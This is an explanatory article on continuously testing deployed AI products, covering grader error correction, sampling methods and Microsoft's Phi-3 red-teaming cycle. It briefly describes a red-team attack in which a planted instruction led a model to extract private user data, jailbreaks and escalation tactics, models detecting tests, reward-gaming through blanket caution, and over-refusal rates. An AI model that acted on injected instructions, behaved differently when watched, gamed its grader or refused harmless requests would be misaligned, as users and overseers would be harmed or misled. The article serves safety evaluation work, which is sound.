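# Continuous safety testing of deployed AI models with human and automated feedback

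## Why testing continues after a model is chosen and released

Continuous safety testing means checking an AI system for wrong or harmful behaviour both before release and for as long as it is in use. It mainly applies to products that run on large language models, the programs that write the replies in chatbots and AI assistants. The company behind such a product samples real conversations, has software and people judge them, fixes what went wrong and tests the fix. It then releases the fix to a few users at first and measures again. Engineers call this a feedback loop. The industry also calls it a "flywheel", after the heavy wheel that keeps an engine turning, because each failure found in use provides material for the next round of repairs and tests.

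Testing before release is now common, but it has limits that more effort will not remove. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out that these tests run in controlled settings, while real users bring situations the tests did not include. The same model can also answer the same question differently at different times. The report is a survey of expert opinion and literature rather than an experiment, based on three workshops and 87 papers. They describe validated monitoring methods as still at an early stage.

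Microsoft's documentation for its Foundry platform divides testing into three stages. A company first selects a base model, the trained model it will build on, by comparing candidates for quality and safety on public test sets or its own data. Before release, it tests the finished application on a fixed set of prompts without live users (offline evaluation) and has people or programs deliberately try to make it fail (red teaming). After release, automated evaluators score a sample of production traffic, the real conversations or tasks that users run on the product. The company also reruns fixed tests on a schedule to detect drift, repeats the red teaming, and receives alerts when outputs fall below a threshold. In a separate post, Microsoft says testing must continue after release because the underlying model is continuously updated, which can change its behaviour in ways that a company's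 own test set does not always reveal. Microsoft sells monitoring tools and so has an interest in this argument, but NIST, which does not sell them, also calls for repeated testing after release.

### What a product adds to a model

A base model takes in a prompt and returns text. A product adds standing instructions, retrieved documents, tools that can search or send or buy, a memory of earlier conversations, and filters on inputs and outputs. Each addition can remove a danger or create one. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), of Microsoft's red team, report in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that attacks on a bare model may not work against the whole system, and that testers who ignore the filters and databases around the model will probably miss real weaknesses. In one operation, they used prompts in a little-used language to discover a product's internal functions,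 which a bare model would not have. They then planted an instruction that made the model write a script to run those functions, and so extracted private user data.

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, measured how much the surrounding software changes a model's safety score. He tested six leading models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and inside three kinds of scaffold (software that feeds a model its prompts and passes on its outputs), and collected 60,112 scored answers. Two scaffolds lowered the average score by 0.8 points each. The third, which splits a question among several calls to the model and merges the replies, lowered it by 7.3 points. Some of that drop is probably a measurement artifact, because the splitting step lost the answer options of multiple-choice questions, and Gringras found separately that changing the question format shifts scores by about 5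 to 20 points. The effect also varied between models. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of truth, the third scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A bare model's score is therefore a poor guide to the safety of any particular combination of model and scaffold, though these results do not establish that products are less safe than the models inside them.

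Users also write differently from test prompts, and language is a well-documented example. In *Script Gap*, Khullar, Desai and colleagues (2025) studied WhatsApp messages to a maternal health charity in India and found that 83% of the Hindi messages and 73% of the Telugu ones used Latin letters instead of the native script. The stronger models were worse at telling emergencies from routine questions in such messages, by 1 to 8 points on average and by as many as 24 for some pairs of model and language. In *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) asked models matched medical questions in English and Hausa. On a scale from −1 (harmful) to 2 (correct), the average score of five small models fell from 1.57 in English to −0.03 in Hausa, while one frontier model's fell only from 2.00 to 1.75. The study's 128 answers are too few to establish exact rates, but the gap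 between the two groups is wide.

### One failure, followed round the loop

Suppose a pharmacy chain runs a chatbot on a model rented from a developer (the example and its numbers are invented). A mother asks how much fever syrup her child may have, writing in Hindi in Latin letters, with the drug's name in English. She gives the child's age as *dhai saal*, two and a half years, but the chatbot reads it as ten years and gives the dose for that age in a polite, fluent reply. The chatbot had passed the pharmacy's tests of dosing questions in English and in Hindi script. Mixed language is common in medicine. Every utterance in *ViMedCSS* (2026), a collection of Vietnamese medical speech, contains a foreign medical term. *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (Winata, Anugraha and colleagues, 2026) found that mixing languages reduced accuracy on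 general-knowledge questions by an average of about 11%.

The product team decides which conversations to sample, within limits that the privacy officer sets because the logs hold health information. The chatbot handles 20,000 conversations a week, and ten of them contain this error, so its prevalence (the share of conversations in which it occurs) is one in 2,000. A random 2% sample will include about one such conversation every five weeks. The team therefore keeps the random sample for estimating rates and adds a second sample of messages that a language detector marks as mixed.

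An automated grader, either a second model or a simpler classifier, labels each conversation in both samples by written criteria. When the grader is a language model, engineers often call it an LLM judge. Its labels determine only which conversations people will see. If the grader also misreads *dhai*, it will pass the wrong dose, so the team lets it label cases "unknown" and sends those cases to people as well.

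An annotator who reads both languages determines what the mother wrote. A pharmacist decides whether the dose was dangerous, and that decision overrides the grader's.

The safety lead then writes an entry in the taxonomy, the guide that defines each kind of failure and shows examples of good and bad responses. *HealMed* (2026), a multilingual test of medical answers, has a comparable entry for replies in the wrong language. Its annotators mark "yes" if the mix of languages hinders comprehension, "maybe" if the effect is unclear, and "no" if the foreign words are only drug names or standard abbreviations. Loose wording in an entry distorts the results that depend on it. The two raters in the Hausa study gave the same verdict on harm for 82.8% of answers, but most answers were plainly harmless, and once Gabriel and colleagues corrected for chance, agreement was only 0.22 on a scale where 1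 is perfect. Nearly all 22 disagreements concerned garbled or evasive replies to an emergency, which one rater counted as harmful because the patient received no urgent advice and the other did not count as harmful. After a written rule resolved the disputed cases, the share of the small models' Hausa answers rated harmful fell from 38% to 25%, although the answers were the same.

The engineers and the product's owner choose the fix. They could correct one misread word, or convert all Latin-letter Hindi into Hindi script before the model receives it. Khullar and colleagues tried the second approach on their triage messages, without retraining the models. GPT-4o's score rose from 75.9 to 80.1, slightly above its 78.5 on messages that arrived in native script. A Qwen3 model's score rose from 70.5 to 78.0, compared with 78.2 on native-script messages.

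Chang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time*, give a mathematical argument for broader repairs that fix a group of related failures at once. Suppose a model has *M* failures, each equally likely to surface in a given round, and an attempt to repair one succeeds with probability *p*. Repairing them one at a time takes (*M*/*p*)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*M*) rounds on average, because the last few are slow to appear. If the failures fall into *K* equal groups, each with a common cause, and an attempt to repair a whole group succeeds with probability *q*, the average is (*K*/*q*)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*K*). For 1,000 failures in 100 groups, with *p* at one half and *q* at one quarter, the formulas give about 15,000 rounds for single repairs and 2,100 for group repairs. The calculation assumes that repaired failures stay repaired and that the failures in each group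 do share a cause. Where failures have no common cause, attempting group repairs takes longer than repairing failures singly, because group repairs are harder.

The test engineer saves the mother's message and several variants as regression tests, which every later version must pass. The engineer also includes plain English questions that the chatbot should still answer directly, so that a version that refuses all dosing questions would fail. Each message must be tested more than once because the chatbot's answers vary. According to Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a system that succeeds 75% of the time will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time.

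A release manager then gives the new version to 1% of users, then 10%, and finally everyone, under stopping rules that the pharmacist has approved. This is called a staged rollout, and returning to the earlier version is called a rollback. If the company picks the 10% at random and compares them with users of the old version, it is also running an A/B test.

The last step is a new measurement on fresh conversations, which the safety lead uses to decide whether to close the entry. A month without errors in the random sample would prove little, since even the old version would have produced only 0.8 expected errors there. The safety lead therefore has to base the decision on the mixed-language sample.

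### What each source of judgement catches

The table draws mostly on a comparison of methods by Anthropic. It reflects its engineers' experience and not a controlled study.

| Source | Catches | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Automated graders | Known failures, across thousands of conversations and on every new version | Failures outside the written criteria; errors that the grader shares with the product |
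| Trained annotators | Tone, ambiguity, broken or mixed language | Fluent answers that only a specialist would recognise as wrong |
| Domain experts | Serious factual errors and their likely consequences | Whatever lies outside the few cases they have time to read |
| User ratings | Problems that nobody anticipated, with real examples attached | Harm that the user does not notice; the views of people who never rate |
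| A/B tests | The effect of a change on what users do | The reason for the effect; rare harms; anything not yet released |
| Red teams | Weaknesses under deliberate attack; new kinds of harm | How often a failure occurs in ordinary use |

User ratings are the weakest of these in the pharmacy case, because the mother received a prompt and courteous answer and might well have rated it highly. Participants in workshops held by Rao and colleagues also said that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when unhappy. Graders have wide coverage but uncertain accuracy, so their raw counts need a statistical correction before they can be used as a failure rate. In red teaming, Bullwinkel and colleagues use automation to test more widely but still regard human judgement as crucial. They also distinguish red teaming from benchmarking, because a benchmark can measure only harms that somebody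 has already defined.

### Three things to change, at three speeds

A loop can end in a change to the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. This route is usually the slowest, taking weeks or months, because someone must gather and label examples, retrain the model, evaluate it and review the release. Chang and colleagues observe that human work limits most of these steps even where training is highly automated, and that old failures can return with each retraining. The pharmacy can retrain a rented model only if the developer offers further training as a service. Otherwise, it can report the error and wait for the next version.

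The product around the model can be changed faster than the model itself. An engineer can rewrite an instruction or add a filter within hours, and most of the time then goes to testing. Anthropic claims that teams with a good set of tests can move to a new model in days, while others need weeks. *Evals for subjective, stateful agents* (Zhu and Arasanipalai, 2026) describes a system that Descript, a maker of video-editing software, uses to test each change of model. The system replays real user projects and returns figures on quality, cost and errors in under six hours.

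Tests can change quickly, and the resulting change in scores is easy to mistake for progress or decline in the model. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of whether an AI system can reproduce published research. An Anthropic researcher then found faults in the test, including a grader that rejected 96.12 when the listed answer was 96.124991. After corrections, and with a less restrictive scaffold, the model scored 95%. A company that revises its criteria therefore has to retest the old model version under the new criteria before comparing it with the new version.

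### Measuring safety and training on the measurement

Test results become less useful as a measurement once developers treat them as a target. Economists call this Goodhart's law, and participants in the NIST workshops named it as a major obstacle to monitoring. Suppose the pharmacy's engineers adjust the chatbot until it passes all forty saved messages. The pass rate then shows that the chatbot handles those forty, which is the purpose of a regression test, but it is little evidence of how the chatbot will respond when another mother words her message differently.

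A developer can also train the main model on a grader's scores. The grader can be a reward model trained on human preferences, sometimes with user ratings added. The main model then learns to give whatever answers score highly. If the pharmacy's grader gives cautious answers high scores, a chatbot that answers every question with "ask your pharmacist" will score well without helping users.

As a precaution, engineers usually keep two separate sets of conversations. They may study and train on one set, but they use the other only for measurement and regularly replace it with new traffic. Fresh traffic also helps with evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Rao and colleagues note that some models have detected when they were being tested, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in ordinary use. Sampling past user conversations avoids this problem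 because the model gave those answers during ordinary use.

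## How human and automated judgements are combined into a failure rate

A company can use methods from medicine and survey research to estimate a single failure rate from an automated grader's many fallible labels and a few thousand human labels, which are more reliable. The choice of method matters most for rare failures, where a plain count of the grader's flags can be wrong by a factor of ten.

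### Why a raw count misleads

Suppose a service handles one million conversations and 100 of them, or one in 10,000, contain a certain serious failure. The grader catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations, so it flags 90 real failures and about 1,000 harmless conversations. About 8% of the flagged conversations contain a failure, and a failure rate calculated from the raw number of flags would be about 11 times the true rate.

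False alarms dominate because harmless conversations outnumber failures by almost 10,000 to one. Catching every failure would add only ten correct flags, while halving the false alarms would remove 500 wrong ones. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pinterest with the same problem. Every day, the system uses a language model as the grader to estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks the rules. If the true share is 0.1%, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of all detections false. Pinterest's engineers therefore write the grader's instructions to minimise false alarms while still catching a required share of violations.

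### Correcting for the grader's errors

Medical screening tests have the same weakness, and the epidemiological correction for it dates from 1978. It uses two properties of the grader. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of harmless conversations that it passes. If *q* is the share of all conversations that the grader flags and *p* is the true failure rate, then

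*p* = (*q* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, *q* is 0.00109, specificity is 0.999 and sensitivity is 0.9. The formula gives 0.00009 divided by 0.899, which is one in 10,000, the true rate.

This works only if the company knows the false-alarm rate very precisely. If the company believes the rate is 0.10% but the grader wrongly flags 0.11% of harmless conversations, the grader flags about 1,190 conversations and the formula gives 2.1 failures in 10,000, about double the true rate. If the real false-alarm rate is 0.09%, the formula gives a failure rate slightly below zero. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) lists such negative results among the method's limitations. To measure a false-alarm rate of 0.10% to within 0.01 percentage points, people would have to label about 380,000 harmless conversations, so the grader would save them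 little work.

The correction is much less delicate for common failures. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) reports on a classifier that flagged security weaknesses in 26.1% of the add-on "skills" for AI agents it checked. On 200 skills with known answers, its sensitivity was 82.5% and its specificity was 94.2%. The correction moved the estimate only to 26.5%, because the missed weaknesses and the false alarms nearly cancelled out. Pinterest corrects its published figure only once the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. In the example of one million conversations, the false-alarm rate is more than nine tenths of the measured rate.

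A grader can also miss failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) estimates a sensitivity of only about 0.2 for a grader of AI agents that carry out transactions over several turns of conversation. If such a grader flags 10% of cases, the true failure rate could be between 29% and 56%. The paper offers this range as a rough illustration, because its sensitivity figure describes patterns of failure, not single turns. In one batch the grader flagged nothing, and the formula cannot recover a failure rate from zero flags.

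Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, tested the correction in a simulation and on real votes. Their simulated grader recognised 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones. It labelled 1,000 answers on its own, and another 200 that also had human labels. Over 10,000 repetitions, 95% confidence intervals around the raw score almost never contained the true value, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. The researchers then tested the correction on human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models, and it reduced the bias for all six models they studied.

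On the same votes, however, none of the seven graders they evaluated was accurate enough to improve on the human labels alone. Averaging the human labels would have given a more precise estimate than using them to correct a grader. Under their formula, with a very large set of graded answers and equal accuracy on good and bad ones, a grader must be right more than 85% of the time to help at a failure rate of 50%, and more than 95% of the time at a rate of 6%. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough to help.

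### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that does not need separate estimates of the grader's sensitivity and specificity. The grader labels a large sample, and both people and the grader label a small one. The estimate is the grader's average label on the large sample plus a correction, which is the average human label minus the average grader label on the small sample.

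Suppose the grader flags 8% of 100,000 conversations, and people label another 1,000 from the same traffic. In this sample, the grader misses 10 failures (1% of the sample) and wrongly flags 30 harmless conversations (3%). The failure rate based on human labels is therefore 2 points lower than the grader's, and subtracting this difference from 8% gives an estimate of 6%.

The standard error, the typical size of the error that comes from the luck of the sample, has one part from each sample:

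standard error = √(variance of the differences / 1,000 + variance of the grader's labels / 100,000)

The variances are 0.0396 and 0.0736, which gives a standard error of about 0.635 percentage points. The 1,000 human labels alone would also give an estimate of 6%, but with a standard error of 0.75 points. The grader's labels therefore add as much precision as about 400 more human labels would.

A later version of the method, PPI++, gives the grader less weight when its labels are less informative. It starts from the human average and adds a fraction, λ, of the difference between the grader's averages on the two samples. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the best λ. In this example it is about 0.61, and the standard error falls to 0.54 points, as if people had labelled about 1,950 conversations. With the best λ and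 large samples, the method is at least as precise as the human labels alone, as *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) explains.

Chen and colleagues compared the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and each of three other models. Each pair had between 414 and 494 votes. The researchers treated a random 10% of these as human-labelled and repeated the split 1,000 times. They wanted intervals that contained the true win rate 90% of the time. PPI++ came close to 90% with intervals 27 to 30 percentage points wide. The sensitivity and specificity correction produced intervals 76 to 96 points wide, which barely narrow down a rate that must lie between 0 and 100. In several comparisons, intervals around the raw scores never contained the true win rate.

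Lee and colleagues nevertheless prefer the older sensitivity and specificity correction, because prediction-powered inference assumes that failures are equally common in both samples. Suppose that in the 6% example an update doubles the true failure rate to 12%, but the team still uses its 1,000 human labels from before the update. If the grader still catches the same share of failures and wrongly flags the same share of harmless conversations, it now flags 12.8% of traffic. Prediction-powered inference subtracts the old 2 points and gives 10.8%. PPI++ gives more weight to the old human labels and estimates 8.9%. The sensitivity and specificity correction gives the correct 12%.

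Prediction-powered inference is more precise when people label fresh conversations from the same traffic that the grader is measuring. If the human labels are old, or come from a collection deliberately filled with failures, only the older correction can remain valid, and only while the grader's error rates stay the same. Fresh labels are safer for a product that changes often.

### Choosing what people read

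When failures are rare, reviewing a random sample wastes most of the reviewers' time. A team can instead sample riskier conversations more often, as long as it records each conversation's chance of selection and weights each reviewed conversation by one divided by that chance.

In the invented pharmacy example, ten of the week's 20,000 conversations contain the dosing error. Suppose all ten are among 1,000 conversations in mixed language. The team reads half of those 1,000 and 1% of the other 19,000, which is 690 conversations in total. It can expect to find about five errors. Five out of 690 is 0.7%, about fourteen times the true rate. Weighting corrects this by counting each mixed-language conversation the team reads as two and each of the others as 100. The five errors then count as ten in 20,000, which matches the true rate.

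Weights remove the bias but can make the estimate unstable. One error among the 190 ordinary conversations would count as 100 errors, and the estimated rate would rise elevenfold. If the team read no ordinary conversations, weighting could not account for the errors in them.

Pinterest's system selects content in proportion to its views multiplied by a risk score from the company's existing safety models. A small minimum weight gives every item some chance of selection, even those the safety models rate as harmless. The risk score is never used as a label. According to Dobi and colleagues, this method found between 6 and 11 times as many violations per labelled item as sampling by views alone. In a simulation with 10,000 labels, it narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Raising the risk score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, because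 a few heavily weighted items then dominated. When the researchers made the risk score less accurate, the intervals widened by up to 63%, but the estimates stayed correct on average. The production figures come from Pinterest, which keeps the actual violation rates confidential, but the paper describes the simulation in enough detail for others to repeat it.

A team can also choose conversations for human review by the grader's uncertainty. *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) sets each item's chance of a human label in proportion to the grader's uncertainty about it, then combines the weighted human labels with the grader's predictions. *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (2026) restates the best rule for estimating an average, which is to make that chance proportional to the square root of the expected squared error. For yes-or-no labels, the expected squared error is the chance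 that the grader is wrong. If the grader errs on 16% of mixed-language messages and 1% of English ones, people would read mixed-language messages at four times the rate of English ones under this rule.

This depends on the grader being uncertain when it is likely to be wrong. The pharmacy's grader could misread *dhai* with full confidence. Reviewers would then see few of those messages, and each one they saw would carry a very large weight. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) warns that poor uncertainty scores lead to noisy estimates and wide intervals, and proposes a more cautious sampling rule. The usual formulas also assume that the team fixes its sampling rule in advance, so a team that changes the rule as results come in needs methods designed for that.

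### What a sample without failures can show

A sample with no failures sets an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* random conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so 3/*n* is the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. Drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that no patient in a trial experienced, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

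The pharmacy's random sample contains 400 conversations a week, so four weeks without an error give an upper limit on the error rate of 3/1,600, or about one in 530. The team would need 6,000 error-free conversations, or 15 weeks of sampling, to bring the limit down to the old version's rate of one in 2,000.

Even large random samples will probably miss very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only a 9.5% chance of appearing in a random sample of one million. Raising that chance to 95% would require a sample of 30 million. Yet a service with a billion conversations would produce about 100 such failures. For the most serious harms, developers therefore also have to rely on red teaming and user reports.

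The 3/*n* rule also assumes that the reviewer or grader recognises every failure. If a grader catches only a fifth of failures and flags nothing in *n* conversations, the upper limit on the failure rate is 15/*n*.

Human reviewers and automated graders can divide this work. In the example of one million conversations, reviewers could read all 1,090 flagged ones and confirm the 90 real failures, which shows that the failure rate is at least 0.9 in 10,000. They could then read a random 30,000 of the conversations that the grader passed. If they found no failures there, the upper limit on the failure rate in that group would be one in 10,000, and the overall rate would lie between about 0.9 and 1.9 in 10,000. This takes about 31,000 human labels, compared with the 380,000 needed to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely, and the result does not depend on the grader's error rates.

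### Disagreement and changing criteria

The methods above treat the human label as the truth. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that people either agree or settle their disagreements by a fixed procedure. In practice, reviewers often disagree. The raters of the Hausa medical answers did, and so did clinicians who assessed ChatGPT's replies to users in distress.

Suppose two reviewers read the same 1,000 conversations. Both mark the same 45 as failures, and only one of them marks another 30. The failure rate is 4.5% if both reviewers must mark a conversation for it to count, and 7.5% if one is enough. This three-point gap is several times the standard error in the earlier example, and reviewing more conversations would not narrow it. The team has to decide which cases count, or publish both figures.

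Disagreement between people also affects how good a grader appears. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 chose the same answer as the human voter in 68.34% of about 55,000 comparisons. Some of the mismatches are the model's mistakes, but another person would not have matched every vote either. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) addresses this by comparing the grader with the whole distribution of human ratings, so that a grader is not penalized for choosing one side of an even split.

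Human reviewers also raise false alarms. If they wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 1,000, they would overstate a one-in-10,000 failure rate about as badly as the grader did. Pinterest checks its grader against the majority vote of three people. If each person independently flagged 1% of harmless items by mistake, the majority would wrongly flag only 0.03%. In practice, reviewers tend to misjudge the same ambiguous cases, so majority voting reduces errors by less than this.

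Reviewers also change their minds about what counts as a failure. In the study reported in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), participants wrote criteria for a model's outputs and then graded the outputs. They added criteria when they met new kinds of bad output, and reinterpreted the criteria they already had. Two participants wanted the model to extract only proper nouns. At first they rejected any output that contained even one other item, but they later adjusted the criterion to fit what the model produced. The paper calls this "criteria drift" and notes that people have to grade outputs to discover the criteria they need for grading.

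Some of these changes are improvements, because the reviewers have noticed a harm that the taxonomy left out. Others may only be adjustments to the particular outputs they saw. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises the question of which kind of change its participants made when they added criteria on formatting and readability after seeing outputs. Both kinds can mean that labels from the first week and the fourth week don't measure the same thing, and the failure rate can shift without any change in the product, as the share of harmful answers did in the Hausa study. A trial round of grading lets the team settle its criteria before it starts to measure.

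### Comparing two versions with one grader

A company usually wants to know whether a new version fails less often than the old one. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how measuring the grader's error rates once and using them for both versions can reverse the result.

Fiedler used exam questions with known answers to compare two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B as graders. He measured each grader's quality by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect grading. On biology questions, Mistral Large scored 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma 3's. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but Mistral Large's raw labels put it 12.7 points behind. A correction that assumed the same grader error rates for both models put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval that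 excluded zero. The correction increased the error because its formula divides by the grader's quality score, so when that score is low, a small difference in the grader's error rates between the two models becomes a large error in the result.

With separate human labels for each model, PPI++ identified the better model but estimated its lead at about 15 points, three times the true lead. On mathematics questions, where the two models were almost equal and the graders were better, its estimate was within about a point of the true difference. Fiedler concludes that when a grader is as poor as in the first comparison, the right response is to make a weaker claim, and that no formula will correct the result.

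A grader's error rates might differ between versions of a model if, for example, one version writes longer answers. Suppose a grader catches 90% of failures in short answers but only 80% in long ones, because errors are harder to spot in a long reply. Ignoring false alarms, a new version that fails equally often but writes long answers instead of short ones would appear to fail about 11% less often. Lee and colleagues mention that length and style can influence a grader, but their basic correction does not account for either.

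A grader may also favour models from its own family, which were trained by the same developer and may share its tendencies. Fiedler's results include one such case, in which a grader from Google's Gemma family labelled answers from Gemma 3. In both subjects, the Gemma grader's raw labels made Gemma 3 look worse against Qwen than it was, and so did Mistral Large's. Two subjects and one pair of models are too few to show whether other graders favour their own family. A team can check its own grader by having people label answers from both versions without knowing which is which, then counting the grader's errors separately by version and by answer length.

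Fiedler also says a published result should state whether the figure is raw or corrected, how many human labels the correction used and which model's answers they cover, the grader's sensitivity and specificity, and the confidence intervals, with the sources of error they include. Without these details, outsiders cannot tell whether a reported drop in failures comes from a better product or from the grader judging its answers less accurately.

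### Revalidating a grader after a change

A measurement of a grader's accuracy applies only to the grader, product and taxonomy it was made with. When the model behind the product changes, the team needs human labels on the new model's answers, because the grader may judge them less accurately than it judged the old model's. Reward models have the same weakness, which Meta encountered while training successive versions of its social chatbots.

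Changing the grader takes less work. As Fiedler notes, the team can run the new grader on conversations that people have already labelled and calculate its error rates without more human labelling. This applies whether the team changes the grader's prompt or its model. The labelled conversations still have to resemble current traffic.

When the taxonomy changes, reviewers have to relabel at least the conversations that the new wording might affect, and the team then has to test the grader against the revised labels.

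A grader can change without notice, for example when a provider updates the model behind it. A practical safeguard is to regrade a fixed set of old answers at regular intervals. If the scores on those answers change, the grader has changed. If they stay steady while scores on new traffic change, the cause is more likely to be the product or its users. *Who Drifted* (2026) studies how to tell these cases apart. It tests its method by replacing a grader with a smaller model and, separately, by instructing the original model to be stricter and to choose the lower score when unsure between two.

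Pinterest combines several of these safeguards. Policy experts label a reference set, and a new measurement goes live only if the grader's results on that set are close enough to theirs. People then check a random part of each day's sample, selected with the same probabilities as the rest, and the experts periodically refresh the reference set. The company keeps the grader on the same model version where it can, and stores the model, prompt and policy version with every label. Dobi and colleagues consider retesting essential after every model update, because the share of violations caught differed by ten percentage points or more between the individual models they tried.

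The team also treats a sudden rise in the violation rate as suspect at first, because when violations are rare, the grader's errors mostly push the figure up. The system relabels the same sample, and experts examine the items that most affect the estimate. If the grader is at fault, the team remeasures the grader's error rates and corrects the figures for the affected days.

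## Microsoft's break-fix cycle for the Phi-3 models

Microsoft published an early account of such a loop in 2024, for its Phi-3 family of small language models. It ran the loop before release, so the failures came from testers rather than users. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (Haider, Perez-Becker et al., 2024) calls this a "break-fix" cycle, in which a red team makes the model fail and the developers then train it on new examples chosen to correct those failures. The three original models have 3.8, 7 and 14 billion weights. The weights are open, so anyone can download and run the models.

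### One round of the cycle

The developers began each round by preparing training data. They took public datasets of prompts with better and worse answers, and improved them partly by having GPT-4 write new answers. They also added their own datasets to address specific risks the red team had reported.

The developers then trained the model in two steps, mixing the safety data with general material. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good example answers. Direct preference optimization then uses pairs of answers to the same prompt to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Abdin, Jacobs and colleagues (2024) explain in *Phi-3 Technical Report* that the developers used examples of unwanted behaviour as the rejected answers. A harmful reply obtained by the red team could therefore be used to train the next version.

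Next, the developers used automated benchmarks to test the safety and general quality of several versions they had trained on different mixtures of data, and passed only the best candidates to the red team. They often repeated the training and benchmark steps several times before the red team saw a model.

Microsoft's central AI Red Team worked independently of the developers and played two kinds of user. The "low-skilled adversary" asks directly for harmful content. In single-turn tests, the team made one such request in English, and in multi-turn tests, GPT-4 wrote the user's messages in conversations of five or eight turns. The "intermediate adversary" tries to get around the model's safety training. In single-turn tests, the team disguised the same requests with common encodings or added publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model ignore its rules. In multi-turn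 tests, people led the model from innocent questions towards harmful ones.

The red team used PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source testing software, to produce prompts and score replies, and its members checked the scores and corrected any errors. The tests covered phishing and cybersecurity, current events, bias, hate speech, sexual content and violence. These categories did not have to match those in the training data, so the red team could find harms that the developers had not trained against.

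At the end of each round, the developers combined the benchmark results and the red team's findings into a list of weaknesses and prepared new data to address them. The red team also considered whether a reply might make users uncomfortable and whether users might trust dangerous advice, and these judgements helped decide what to work on next. Haider and colleagues say they completed several rounds but do not give the number.

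### What improved and what did not

Haider and colleagues measured the overall effect by running prompts from the red team on the models before and after the cycle. They chart the results by harm category and report that harmful output fell by 75% on average. The "before" models had received no safety training, so the figure combines the effect of the first round with that of all later ones. It therefore does not test the claim that repeated rounds removed many more risks than a single round would have.

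The benchmark results are more detailed but cover only the finished models. The table compares these models with Meta's Llama-3 and Phi-2, Microsoft's previous small model. All figures are percentages. In the first four rows, which come from Microsoft's internal benchmark, lower is better.

| Test | Phi-2 | Phi-3-mini | Phi-3-small | Phi-3-medium | Llama-3 (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave out protected content, such as song lyrics | 24.0 | 24.0 | 25.3 | 25.1 | 37.3 |
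| Continued harmful text | 2.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Summarised harmful text harmfully | 14.4 | 10.0 | 11.0 | 11.2 | 8.2 |
| Gave in to a jailbreak | 15.0 | 12.3 | 10.7 | 11.1 | 13.0 |
| Refused unsafe prompts (higher is better) | 1.5 | 75.0 | 96.5 | 79.0 | 81.5 |
| Refused harmless prompts (lower is better) | 0.4 | 23.2 | 26.4 | 12.4 | 2.4 |

Phi-2 differs from Phi-3 in more than its safety training, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of what the cycle achieved. Phi-3 continued harmful text much less often than Phi-2 and was only modestly better at resisting jailbreaks, while its results on protected content did not improve. On DecodingTrust, a public benchmark that mostly tests whether a model recognises problems, Phi-3-small scored far higher than Phi-2 on privacy but lower on fairness (0.589 against 0.668). The fairness score measures whether answers stay the same when only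 a detail such as gender changes.

The last two rows come from XSTest, a public set of 200 unsafe and 250 harmless prompts. Phi-3-small refused 193 of the unsafe prompts, but also 66 of the harmless ones. Phi-3-medium refused 31 harmless prompts and Llama-3 refused six, a wider gap than Haider and colleagues suggest when they describe Llama-3 as comparable to Phi-3-medium and slightly better. XSTest is designed to expose excessive refusals, so ordinary users would probably encounter fewer of them.

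All of this grading took place inside Microsoft. On the internal benchmark, GPT-4 played the adversary and graded the replies, and it had also written some of the training answers. If GPT-4 wrongly classifies a certain kind of answer as safe, Phi-3 could learn to give that kind of answer and then pass the test. The red team's manual checks offer some protection, but only in the red team's own tests.

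No independent group appears to have published a repeat of the Phi-3 tests. The closest outside evidence comes from tests of a later model, Phi-4, with different prompts. The ADL, a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, tested several open models, including Phi-4, and found that none tried to refuse a prompt about an antisemitic conspiracy theory.

### Later Phi models

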